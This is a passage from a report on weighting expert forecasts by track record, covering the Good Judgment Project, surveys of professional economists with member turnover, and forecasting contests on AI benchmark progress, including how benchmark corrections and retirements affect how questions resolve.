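The evidence therefore suggests that somewhere between 20 and 60 closed questions are needed, though no forecaster had to answer them all. The paid workers had made an average of only nine forecasts each when the twentieth question closed. An expert panel might need fewer closed questions if every member answers every question.

Even then, a track record only partly predicts later accuracy. Himmelstein and colleagues split each season's questions into two halves by closing date and correlated people's scores across them. The correlation was about 0.4 for the volunteers and between 0.54 and 0.66 for the paid workers, depending on the scoring method. At 0.4, scores in the first half explain only 16% of the variance in scores in the second.

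The scoring method matters because questions get easier to forecast as their deadlines approach, so someone who joins a question in its last week will look better than someone who answered in the first. Himmelstein and colleagues tried a plain average of standardised scores and a model that corrects for timing and for how well each question separates good forecasters from bad ones. After 80 questions had closed, predictions based on the plain average explained 34% of the differences in volunteers' later accuracy, while those based on the model explained 57%.

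### The top 2%

After the first season, the Good Judgment Project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, the first superforecasters, in five elite teams. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that the project chose them by rank alone at the end of a season that lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. A forecaster's record starts to be useful after only 20 to 60 questions have closed, but identifying the top 2% takes more evidence than telling good forecasters from poor ones.

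According to *Research summary prediction polling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the top 2% of forecasters from the first year stayed ahead of their peers in the second. Penn Today, the university's own news service, reported in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that the superforecasters' combined forecasts were about 30% better than the intelligence community's. By then the superforecasters were also working with other excellent forecasters, so the 30% reflects both selection and teamwork.

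### Three adjustments to a simple average

The competing groups had to combine many people's forecasts into one probability per question. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017), which reports an experiment with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events, describes the Good Judgment Project's method. The method adjusts a simple average by giving more weight to people with good records, discounting old forecasts, and recalibrating the result, usually by pushing it away from 50%.

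A simple version of the first two adjustments gives forecaster i the weight

wᵢ = qᵢ · 2^(−tᵢ/h),

where qᵢ rises with past accuracy, tᵢ is the age of the forecast in days, and h is the number of days after which a forecast counts half. The weighted average is

m = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

and the third adjustment turns it into

P = mᵃ / (mᵃ + (1 − m)ᵃ),

with a greater than 1. An analyst sets h and a by trying values on questions that have already closed.

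The third adjustment corrects for hedging by forecasters who each have only part of the evidence. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each then finds a different, independent clue that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all three clues would say 93%. If all three had read the same article, 70% would be right. How far to move the average toward 0% or 100% therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

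In an invented example, Ana says 80% today, Ben said 70% ten days ago, and Cem said 30% twenty days ago. Ana has a q of 2 because of her record, and Ben and Cem each have a q of 1. The half-life h is ten days and a is 2. The last two columns use the tournament's Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

| Step | Combined forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 60% | 0.32 | 0.72 |
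| Weight by past accuracy | 65% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Also discount old forecasts | 74% | 0.14 | 1.08 |
| Also push away from 50% | 89% | 0.03 | 1.57 |

Each step helps if the event happens and hurts if it does not. The method helps overall only if the adjusted forecasts lean toward the actual outcome often enough, and it takes many closed questions to find out whether they do.

Updating the weights helped in the tournament. *Research summary prediction polling* reports a 35% gain over an unweighted average from the project's whole algorithm. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compares the polls with a prediction market, in which people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. The market was more accurate than the polls' simple average, but team polls beat the market once the three adjustments were applied. In Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*,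 Atanasov says the weights reflected people's behaviour as well as their track records.

Himmelstein and colleagues measured the effect of the weighting step alone in the successor tournament. They estimated forecasters' skill from the earlier questions, ranked them, and used the ranks as weights on later questions. The table shows the combined forecasts' Brier scores on those later questions, again on a scale from 0 to 2.

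| Basis of the weights | Volunteers, 2018 | Paid workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| First-day information only | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| Past performance, plain average | 0.251 | 0.323 |
| Past performance, fuller model | 0.238 | 0.324 |
| First-day information and fuller model | 0.236 | 0.325 |

Weighting forecasters by past performance improved the combined score by up to 12% in the first season and 5% in the second. Both gains were measured on questions that were not used to set the weights, so they are better evidence than the reef study's results. If the gains were similar in the earlier tournament, most of the 35% improvement there came from the other two adjustments.

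Among the volunteers, weights based only on first-day information did as well as weights based on 60 closed questions. A designer who cannot wait could start with the first-day weights and switch to outcome-based ones as questions close. But the tests took the volunteers 51 minutes on average, and busy specialists may not agree to spend that long on number puzzles. The fuller model also improved little on the plain average in the second season, although it was better at predicting individuals' accuracy.

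The details of the formula seem to matter less than one might expect. *Robust forecast aggregation* describes one of the project's two most accurate algorithms at the end of the tournament, a form of regression that is less sensitive to outliers. The other, a variant of logistic regression, was slightly more accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that the skill of the people in the crowd may matter more than how one elicits or combines their forecasts.

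### The IDEA groups

Another team in the tournament used the IDEA protocol from the reef study, in which participants make a private estimate, discuss the question, and then make a second private estimate. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues analysed the team's data in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* to see whether past performance predicts future performance. Over the four years, 150 participants answered at least one of 155 yes/no questions. Only eight took part every year, and nobody answered more than 96 questions.

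The team divided participants into groups of about ten and put the previous year's best performers into a "super-group". It did not tell them their group was special, so pride in the title could not explain any advantage. The team averaged each group's second estimates with equal weights and compared the groups' Brier scores. The super-group did better than the others in every year that had one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

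Hanea and colleagues read this as support for using track records. Alone, it is weak support. The results pointed in the same direction each time, which is some evidence, and luck can hide a real difference in groups as small as ten. The much larger samples of Mellers and Himmelstein make the same conclusion more convincing.

For 2013–14, Hanea and colleagues also had enough data to weight the super-group's members with the Classical Model. The combined forecasts improved slightly, but again the improvement was not statistically significant. Because the same questions were used to set and test the weights, this result adds almost no evidence that weighting helps. It was also a hard test, because the members had all done well the year before and may have differed little in skill.

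Hanea and colleagues write that no other team in the tournament considered performance weights, but *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* shows that the Good Judgment Project used them.

Participants gave a lower and an upper bound around each probability. Among those who had answered at least 20 questions, the width of these bounds was not reliably related to accuracy, so narrow bounds could not be used to identify the better forecasters. Participants who commented more and shared more sources in the discussion were more accurate.

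### The next question of the same kind

In all of this work, the seeds and the targets were the same sort of question. A forecaster's results on elections and debt ratings in spring set the weight for questions on the same subjects in autumn. Mellers and colleagues found that people who were good at short questions also tended to be good at long ones, but the long questions lasted about a year at most. Himmelstein and colleagues leave open whether their results hold in subjects where the forecasters have real expertise. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists later faced the problem of forecasting over much longer horizons.

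One reason for doubt is that the strongest single predictor of accuracy in the first two seasons was how often people revised their forecasts. Its correlation with the Brier score was −0.49 (negative because lower scores are better), compared with −0.23 for the most predictive intelligence test. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast, the benefit of revising disappeared, while the other predictors still correlated with accuracy. An expert who gives a single estimate of a risk in 2035 can't revise it. Scores on first forecasts would therefore be a fairer basis for weighting a panel of such experts than scores averaged over a question's life.

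An AI panel could easily copy the flow of questions. If five closed each month, it would have 20 outcomes four months after the first deadlines arrived, and 60 after a year. The adjustments would be harder to copy. A half-life of ten days makes sense for a question about a ceasefire but not for one about the next decade. Pushing the average away from 50% is even riskier, because AI specialists read many of the same papers and test results, so their evidence overlaps. With a set to 2, as in the example, a combined 5% chance of catastrophe would become 0.3%. IARPA's teams could check such a correction against hundreds of closed questions, but a panel on AI catastrophe has no closed questions to use for that check.

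## Forecasters who leave and join in long-running economic surveys

A panel that answers new questions for years will lose some members and gain others. The best records of this turnover come from two quarterly surveys of economists, one in the United States and one in the euro area. Statisticians have used both to test whether weights based on past accuracy still help when the membership changes. Most research on combining forecasts does not address this problem, as McAlinn (2020) observes in the abstract of *Bayesian updating rules for entry and exit of forecast*.

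### Two panels of economists

The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the US Survey of Professional Forecasters in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Bürgi (2023), in *How to Deal With Missing Observations in Surveys of Professional Forecasters*, counts almost 450 contributors over 210 quarterly surveys. The average contributor gave 19 forecasts, answering about 9% of the surveys. Even in 2020 alone, the 49 people who answered at least one of the four surveys missed about a quarter of the forecasts they could have made.

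The European Central Bank (ECB) has run its own survey since 1999. Professional forecasters, mostly at banks and research institutes, predict inflation, economic growth and unemployment for horizons from the current year to five years ahead. According to *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*, by Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues, an average of 58 of the 75 active panel members answer each survey. No forecaster has answered every survey, but 16 have answered more than 90% of them.

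These steady numbers depend on recruitment. Without new members, the active panel would have shrunk to around 50 and the number of answers per survey to around 40. Some members left because their organisations merged, and others because their organisations joined forecasting networks and no longer made independent forecasts. A few withdrew because they had too much work or too few resources.

### Why weights fail on such records

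The average US contributor answered 19 of the 210 surveys. If those surveys were scattered at random, two such contributors would share fewer than two on average. People tend to answer in stretches, so contributors from the same period share more than that, and many other pairs share none.

Turnover among forecasters is a serious problem for least squares, the standard statistical way to set weights. An analyst looks for the weights that would have given the combined forecast the smallest squared errors in the past, which requires estimating how large each forecaster's errors are and how closely each pair's errors move together. Twenty forecasters make 190 pairs, and if two forecasters never answered the same survey, there is no data on how their errors move together. Analysts usually solve this by dropping everyone with a short record.

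The Classical Model needs only each expert's own record, but gaps distort its scores too, partly because some periods are harder to forecast than others. In the ECB survey, one-year inflation forecasts missed by an average of 0.69 percentage points in both 1999–2008 and 2009–2019, but by 3.44 points in 2020–2023. A forecaster who left in 2019 almost certainly has a better raw record than one who joined in 2020. The forecasts were also slightly too high on average in 2009–2019 and about three points too low in 2020–2023, so a habit of expecting low inflation would have helped a forecaster in the decade before 2020 and hurt one afterwards.

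Another reason is that statistical accuracy is a p-value, and even a poorly calibrated expert is unlikely to get a low p-value from only a few questions. Expert B in the earlier example scored 0.25 after four seed questions and 0.007 after twelve, so skipping the last eight would have preserved the higher score. An analyst can avoid rewarding experts for skipping questions by using the same N in everyone's formula, but if that N is small, the scores no longer separate good experts from bad ones.

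New members have no score. Giving them zero weight wastes their answers, and giving them an average weight assumes skill they have not yet shown.

If poor forecasters tended to drop out of a survey, a long record would itself be a sign of skill. Capistrán and Timmermann looked for this pattern in the US survey in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts* (working paper 2008, journal article 2009). Among people with at least ten forecasts, those with longer records were less likely to leave. Accuracy was related to leaving for only a few of the variables, and often the more accurate forecasters left. This suggests that departures had little to do with skill, although the test excludes everyone who left after only a few surveys.

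### Simulated panels with gaps

Capistrán and Timmermann also measured how much gaps reduce the value of weights. They simulated an economic variable driven by two hidden factors, and forecasts that followed those factors imperfectly. They compared ways of combining the forecasts across 10,000 runs, first with complete records and then with gaps like those in the US survey.

To imitate the gaps, the analysts estimated how often real members return. A regular member who answers one survey has an 84% chance of answering the next, and one who misses a survey has a 41% chance. For irregular members, the chances are 69% and 3%. The least-squares methods needed forecasters with at least 20 consecutive forecasts, but at these rates only about 4% of regular members who start answering will complete 20 surveys in a row. In about a third of the periods, too few forecasters qualified, and the analysts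 had to use equal weights instead.

The table shows results for 20 forecasters of unequal skill over 100 periods. The figures are mean squared errors relative to equal weights, so 0.80 means an error 20% smaller. They come from an earlier draft that Capistrán and Timmermann (2007) presented under the same title.

| Method | Complete records | Records with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Best past forecaster alone | 0.81 | 0.98 |
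| Least squares | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Least squares, shrunk towards equal weights | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Bias-adjusted average | 0.73 | 0.56 |

With gaps, the first three methods lost nearly all their advantage over equal weights.

The bias-adjusted average, which Capistrán and Timmermann propose, does not weight individuals. The analyst takes the plain average of whatever forecasts arrive and corrects it:

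adjusted forecast = α + β · average.

Regressing past outcomes on the panel's past averages gives the intercept α and the slope β. If the panel's average has been half a point too low for years, α raises it by half a point. A forecaster who answers only once still contributes to that survey's average, so the method discards no data.

However, the right β can depend on how many people answer. Suppose each forecast equals the predictable part of the outcome plus independent noise with the same variance as that part. Then β should be N/(N + 1), which is 0.95 for 20 forecasters and 0.80 for four. A correction estimated on a full panel would therefore be slightly wrong for a smaller one.

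The method also needs a quantity that is forecast and measured repeatedly, such as quarterly inflation. A panel on AI risk that answers a single question about 2035 has no series of past averages and outcomes from which to estimate α and β.

### Equal weights on real data

On real forecasts the gains were smaller. Capistrán and Timmermann applied the methods to 14 variables from the US survey, with 77 test forecasts one quarter ahead and 74 four quarters ahead. Least squares did worse than equal weights for every variable. On average, only two methods beat equal weights. One used either the plain or the bias-adjusted average, whichever had fitted the past better, and was the most accurate method for close to half the variables. The other gave forecasters with long records more weight if their past errors were small, and gave everyone else an equal weight. Capistrán and Timmermann did not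 test whether the differences could be due to chance.

The 2007 draft has detailed results for inflation. These are root mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Equal weights, only people with ten forecasts in a row | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Best past forecaster alone | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| Least squares | 2.92 | 1.21 |
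| Bias-adjusted average | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Excluding forecasters with short records made the one-quarter forecasts worse and the four-quarter forecasts better, so these data don't support excluding them in general.

In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) ran a similar comparison on the ECB survey. They tried performance weights, least squares, shrinkage and averages that leave out extreme forecasts. Only a few of these beat equal weights at forecasting economic growth and unemployment. The evidence for alternatives to equal weights was stronger for inflation, but they saw no reason for the survey to stop using equal weights in its headline figures. When analysts try many methods on one short series, a few will beat equal weights by luck.

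Weights did somewhat better in the intelligence tournaments, perhaps because the forecasters there differed more. Economists share much of their error, and weights can't remove an error that everyone makes. Allayioti and colleagues trace around 80% of the error in one-year inflation forecasts to wrong assumptions about oil prices, interest rates, exchange rates and wages, and ECB respondents disagree relatively little about these. Shared error could also limit the value of weights in a panel of AI specialists who all rely on the same published trends.

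### Filling the gaps

An analyst can also estimate the missing forecasts. Capistrán and Timmermann assumed that each person's forecasts follow a slowly drifting level with noise around it. They used the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts with a guess at the size of the drift and the noise and uses it to estimate the missing forecasts. It then re-estimates the drift and noise from the completed record, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Capistrán and Timmermann filled gaps only for people who left and came back. Filling the gaps gave modest gains in most simulations but did no better than equal weights on the real data.

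Genre and colleagues used a simpler rule to fill in missing forecasts, which assumes that people who differ from the average continue to differ in the same direction. If someone's last forecast was 0.4 points above the average and such differences usually halve by the next survey, the analyst fills in a value 0.2 points above the new average.

Bürgi tested this rule by deleting 10% of the forecasts in a Bloomberg survey and trying to recover them. For growth in the current quarter, the rule's estimates were off by 0.20 points, compared with 0.22 for filling in the panel's average and 0.35 for repeating the person's last forecast. But the choice of rule made little difference to the combined forecasts. Only one comparison was significant at the 10% level, although with just ten test quarters Bürgi could have missed real differences.

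Filled-in answers are unsuitable for scoring experts on seed questions, because an expert who skips a question and is assigned the panel's average gets credit for other people's judgement.

### Which designs lose their scores

Dropout doesn't harm every design. Suppose 100 experts answer the target questions in January, and the panel loses 5% of its remaining members before each of twelve monthly rounds. By the twelfth round, 100 × 0.95¹² ≈ 54 experts are left.

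| Design | Experts with a complete score | Of these, experts whose target answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and targets together in January | 100 | 100 |
| Seeds in January, targets asked again in the twelfth round | 100 | 54 |
| Targets in January, one seed in each monthly round | 54 | 54 |

In the first design, people can leave as soon as they have answered. When the outcomes arrive, the analyst scores their forecasts and uses the scores to weight the target answers they already gave. The reef study used this design and lost nobody during its six-month wait.

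The second design gives everyone a score, but 46 of the scores belong to people who do not give a new answer. This problem is worst when a few experts hold most of the weight. In the Great Lakes study, two of the nine specialists held all the weight. At the dropout rate in this example, there is a 29% chance that both would return after a year and a 21% chance that neither would.

The third design produces incomplete scores. About 74 experts answer at least six of the twelve seeds, but the last seed has only 54 answers. New recruits could bring the panel back to 100, but they would have missed the earlier seeds. Answering those seeds late would not fix this, because some of the outcomes would already be public.

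Some forecasters who miss a round return later. At the rates Capistrán and Timmermann estimated, about 73 of 100 regular US forecasters who answer one survey will also answer the one a year later. If nobody returned after missing a survey, only 50 would. Organisers should therefore keep inviting people who skip a round.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask all the seed questions in the first sitting, even if some take a year to resolve. This requires nothing extra and turns the third design into the first. But the scores then measure only how well people forecast on one date, not how well they update.

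Paying people only when they finish may help keep them in a panel, but there is little evidence for this. The Good Judgment Project, which paid people for answering enough questions, lost few of them during a season and probably far more between seasons. The project made everyone the same offer, so nobody knows how many would have stayed without it. If a panel has to return after a year, it seems sensible to hold back part of the payment until then.

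Shorter rounds should help retain experts who would otherwise leave because of the workload, which was the main reason for leaving in the reef study but a minor one in the ECB survey. Fewer rounds might also help. If each request drives away 5% of the remaining panel, 81 of 100 experts are left after four quarterly rounds, compared with 54 after twelve rounds. If experts leave because they change jobs, the number of rounds makes no difference.

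For short records, the usual advice is to pull the weights towards equality. In the version that Capistrán and Timmermann tested, the analyst gives the estimated weights the share

ψ = 1 − κN/(T − N − 2)

and equal weights the rest, where N is the number of forecasters, T is the number of past periods, and κ sets the strength of the pull. If ψ comes out negative, the analyst sets it to zero. With 20 forecasters and κ = 1, the weights stay equal until the panel has more than 42 periods of data, which is over ten years in a quarterly survey. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, get a similar effect by requiring the weights to be positive and add up to one. They report good results on the ECB survey even with many forecasters.

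Some members of an AI panel have long records and others have almost none, so it would make more sense to set the pull toward the panel's average separately for each expert. For example, the expert's own score could get a share of n/(n + 20), where n is the number of that expert's resolved questions, and the panel's average could get the rest. The expert's share would be 20% with five questions and 75% with 60. The 20 is only a guess, and an analyst should check it on questions that were not used to set the weights.

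Scores also need adjusting for difficulty when people answer different questions. The intelligence tournament compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. In the ECB survey, the same comparison would keep a three-point miss in 2022 from counting as a failure if everyone else missed by four. Results from the successor tournament suggest correcting for timing as well.

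However, if the best forecasters leave, the rest will look better by comparison without having improved. In the US survey, accuracy was only weakly linked to departure, which suggests that this did little harm there. It could do more harm in an AI panel, for instance if the best-informed members leave for jobs where they can't share their forecasts.

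## Forecasts of AI benchmarks scored a year later

AI developers test their systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. New records appear every few months, so an organiser can ask experts in January what the record will be in December and have the answer within a year. Benchmarks are therefore an obvious source of prospective seeds for a panel on AI. Two projects show how well this works: a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, began in 2021, and a survey about the year 2025.

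### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 participants gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. Of the other two, one tests whether systems can recognise actions in videos, and the other tests whether they can classify images despite small changes meant to fool them. The prizes came to about $80 per participant for each benchmark, spread over the four years.

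| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four questions were independent and the intervals well calibrated, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time. But the MATH and MMLU questions were not independent, since both scores depend on progress in language models. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions.

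That limit does not explain the miss on MATH, where progress was much faster than predicted, according to *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022). Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, which used software without the limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

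The result also depended on a single day. Google's Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low, and someone who expected no progress would have scored best. Asking about the same benchmark at several dates, as Steinhardt did, makes an expert's score depend less on one publication date.

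### The second year

After the first results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, based on an hour-long exercise with his research group. He published them with his reasons in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* in July 2022. For MATH, he extrapolated the past pace of improvement and allowed for a slowdown, listed technical changes that could each add a few points, and counted how often new leading language models had appeared. He used that count to estimate a 12% chance of no significant progress.

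| Test | Hypermind median, July 2022 | Steinhardt's median | Result, June 2023 | Position in Steinhardt's distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 73% | 69.6% | 41st percentile |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 82% | 86.4% | 66th percentile |

The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave forecasts similar to Steinhardt's and did slightly better. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that Hypermind's participants did worst. The MMLU result again fell far outside their forecast distribution, although they had a month longer than Steinhardt and could have read his reasoning.

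Two outcomes are weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but Steinhardt could also check his reasons. He correctly expected MMLU scores to rise mainly through larger and better-trained models. On MATH he named most of the sources of improvement, but forgot that larger models would also learn from more data and that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respects. A designer with few seeds could ask experts for short written reasons and check those too.

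Steinhardt also compared AI experts with superforecasters, using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament had asked about scores in 2024 and 2030, which were not yet known in 2023, so Steinhardt used the latest Metaculus forecasts for 2024 in place of actual scores. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the AI experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. If the Metaculus forecasts were right, both groups expected too little progress or were overconfident, and the superforecasters were further off.

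This is weak evidence for preferring AI experts. It compares forecasts only with other forecasts, on two related questions, and Steinhardt notes that the experts may have heard of Minerva before they answered. His impression a year earlier had been that researchers underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. But that impression came from informal conversations, and he suspects that researchers do better when they have to write down numbers.

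AI specialists may also know results before the public does. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, someone who took part in both contests wrote that they skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months. For such a person, a prospective seed is a retrospective one with a known answer. A panel that includes employees of AI companies should let them skip questions whose answers they already know, or at least ask what they know.

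Both tests are now close to their ceilings. OpenAI reported scores above 90% for its o1 model in 2024, while Hypermind's original forecast of the MATH score for June 2025 was 52%. A new forecasting question about either test would mostly concern the last few problems, some of which have wrong answer keys. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish them.

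### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 to record expectations before the outcomes were known. The survey had 421 respondents, who could skip any question. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) gives the questions and the rules for resolving them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results.

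Most respondents came through social media and a newsletter. Almost three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

The last column of the table shows how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

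| Question | Value given at the time | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
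| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Across the seven questions, 77% of the intervals contained the result, which is close to the intended 80% and better than in the first round of the reef study. However, at most about 40% of the respondents to each question gave usable intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, because the result was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis.

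Respondents underestimated Cybench and revenue the most, and in both cases the organisers had given them an outdated starting value. The organisers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue figure relied on August 2024 data for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Giving respondents that figure would have reduced the error but not removed it, since many expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Seed questions that include background figures therefore partly test whether those figures are current.

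Forecasters also answered four more questions about whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models by the end of 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI lists all three as having happened. These medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so the question about it had no result.

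Overall, the respondents were better at forecasting benchmarks than at forecasting what companies would earn or what risks they would report. This matters for weighting experts on AI risk, because the target questions are about consequences in the world. Epoch AI compares the medians for each question, which cannot show whether the best forecasters of benchmarks were also the best forecasters of revenue. A correlation across respondents would help show this.

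### Early and late answers

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model's reported FrontierMath score of 24% was above the median forecast earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025, a year later. People who answered after the announcement gave higher forecasts, and their median for FrontierMath turned out somewhat too high.

A single ranking of all respondents therefore mixes skill with when people answered. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its staff, came 41st out of 413 overall but 8th out of the 138 who answered before the announcement. His colleague Jonas Vollmer came 10th overall and 8th among the 275 who answered later. Weights based on the overall ranking would have put Vollmer well ahead of Kokotajlo, although each ranked near the top among people with the same information as him.

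### Accuracy and beliefs about timelines

Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly lower on the five benchmarks than those who expected it later, averaging −0.014 against +0.059, where a higher score is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and a difference of this size would often arise by chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI does not compare accuracy by respondents' views on risk, although the organisers collected those views partly to make that comparison.

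People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for human-level AI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how far they trust benchmarks. If that is the main disagreement on a panel, seed questions about benchmarks will give both sides similar weights and leave the combined date almost unchanged.

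Respondents with later dates for human-level AI forecast the benchmarks as well as those with earlier dates. This is a good reason not to infer from accurate benchmark forecasts that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the respondents' median date, which AI Futures Project remarks such accuracy would "naively" suggest. The comparison does not show that beliefs about timelines are unrelated to skill, because the scores cover only one year and five correlated benchmarks, and the survey included few real sceptics, with 90% of respondents expecting human-level AI by 2040.

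AI Futures Project and AI Digest opened a second round, for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its questions cover benchmarks, revenue, public opinion, and how much AI speeds up people's work, and most of the outcomes will not be known until the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 round, but she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that her separate January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete looked clearly too low by early March.

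### When the benchmark changes

An AI benchmark's tasks, answers or testing procedure may change before a forecast resolves. Some of this happened in the 2025 survey. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the seven tasks in the question, and it came from Gemini 3 Pro, while two strong rivals had no score. An update in July 2025 changed most OSWorld tasks. For FrontierMath, OpenAI measured the starting value of 24% with its o3 model, but Epoch AI measured the final result and had never found more than about 19% for the same model.

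Steinhardt's MATH rules show how much the conditions matter. They accepted the best score from a published paper or a company's official announcement, as long as the model had not trained on the test questions. The paper with the 69.6% result also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but the method's training data broke the rules. Soon afterwards, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, and readers of *AI forecasting two years in* disputed whether this should count. A comment on one Metaculus question said calculators were banned, but the text of another question did not mention the ban.

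Three events in 2026 show how a question can break even if the rule names the benchmark and the date.

**SWE-bench Verified** has 500 software problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had not seen the answers might not score much above 84%. The 2025 survey's median forecast of 88% was higher than the official result, but faulty problems may account for part of the error. Epoch AI had earlier doubted this explanation because other estimates put the share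 of faulty problems at 5–10%.

A question about the record at the end of 2026 would also suffer if companies stopped reporting scores. A rule that avoids both problems could read:

> The result is the highest single-attempt score from Epoch AI's own tests by 31 December. Problems do not count if a published audit has shown that they reject correct solutions. If Epoch AI stops testing, the organisers will test the three leading models.

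To apply this rule, the organisers need results for each problem. Suppose a model solves 404 of the 500. With the 82 faulty problems removed, its score could be from 77% to 97%, depending on how many of those 82 it solved.

Cancelling the question when a benchmark fails is simpler, but it can bias the experts' scores. Developers often abandon a benchmark because models have become too good at it. Cancelling these questions removes cases of fast progress, so experts who expected fast progress lose credit for being right. If a benchmark is retired because it is saturated, the question should instead resolve at the last valid score.

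**FrontierMath.** In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, as it explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, and the hardest section went from 50 problems to 43. Keeping the old version would have been clear but would have preserved its errors. Using the new version without conditions would have scored experts on a test they had not seen. A middle course could read:

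> Only problems in both the January version and the latest version count, and the latest answers apply. If fewer than 80% of the January problems remain, the question is void.

If all 43 problems in the hardest section came from the original 50, then 86% remained and the question would still count. The experts need to see this rule before they answer, since someone who expects wrong answer keys to hold scores down will give a lower forecast for the uncorrected version. The corrections also make the 2025 result less impressive. The median forecast of 40% was very close to the measured score of 40.7%, but that score came from problems that still contained the errors.

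**ARC-AGI-3** tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the tasks and passes on the model's actions, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the first score to compare models. Rules like Steinhardt's, which take the highest officially reported score, would have counted the second.

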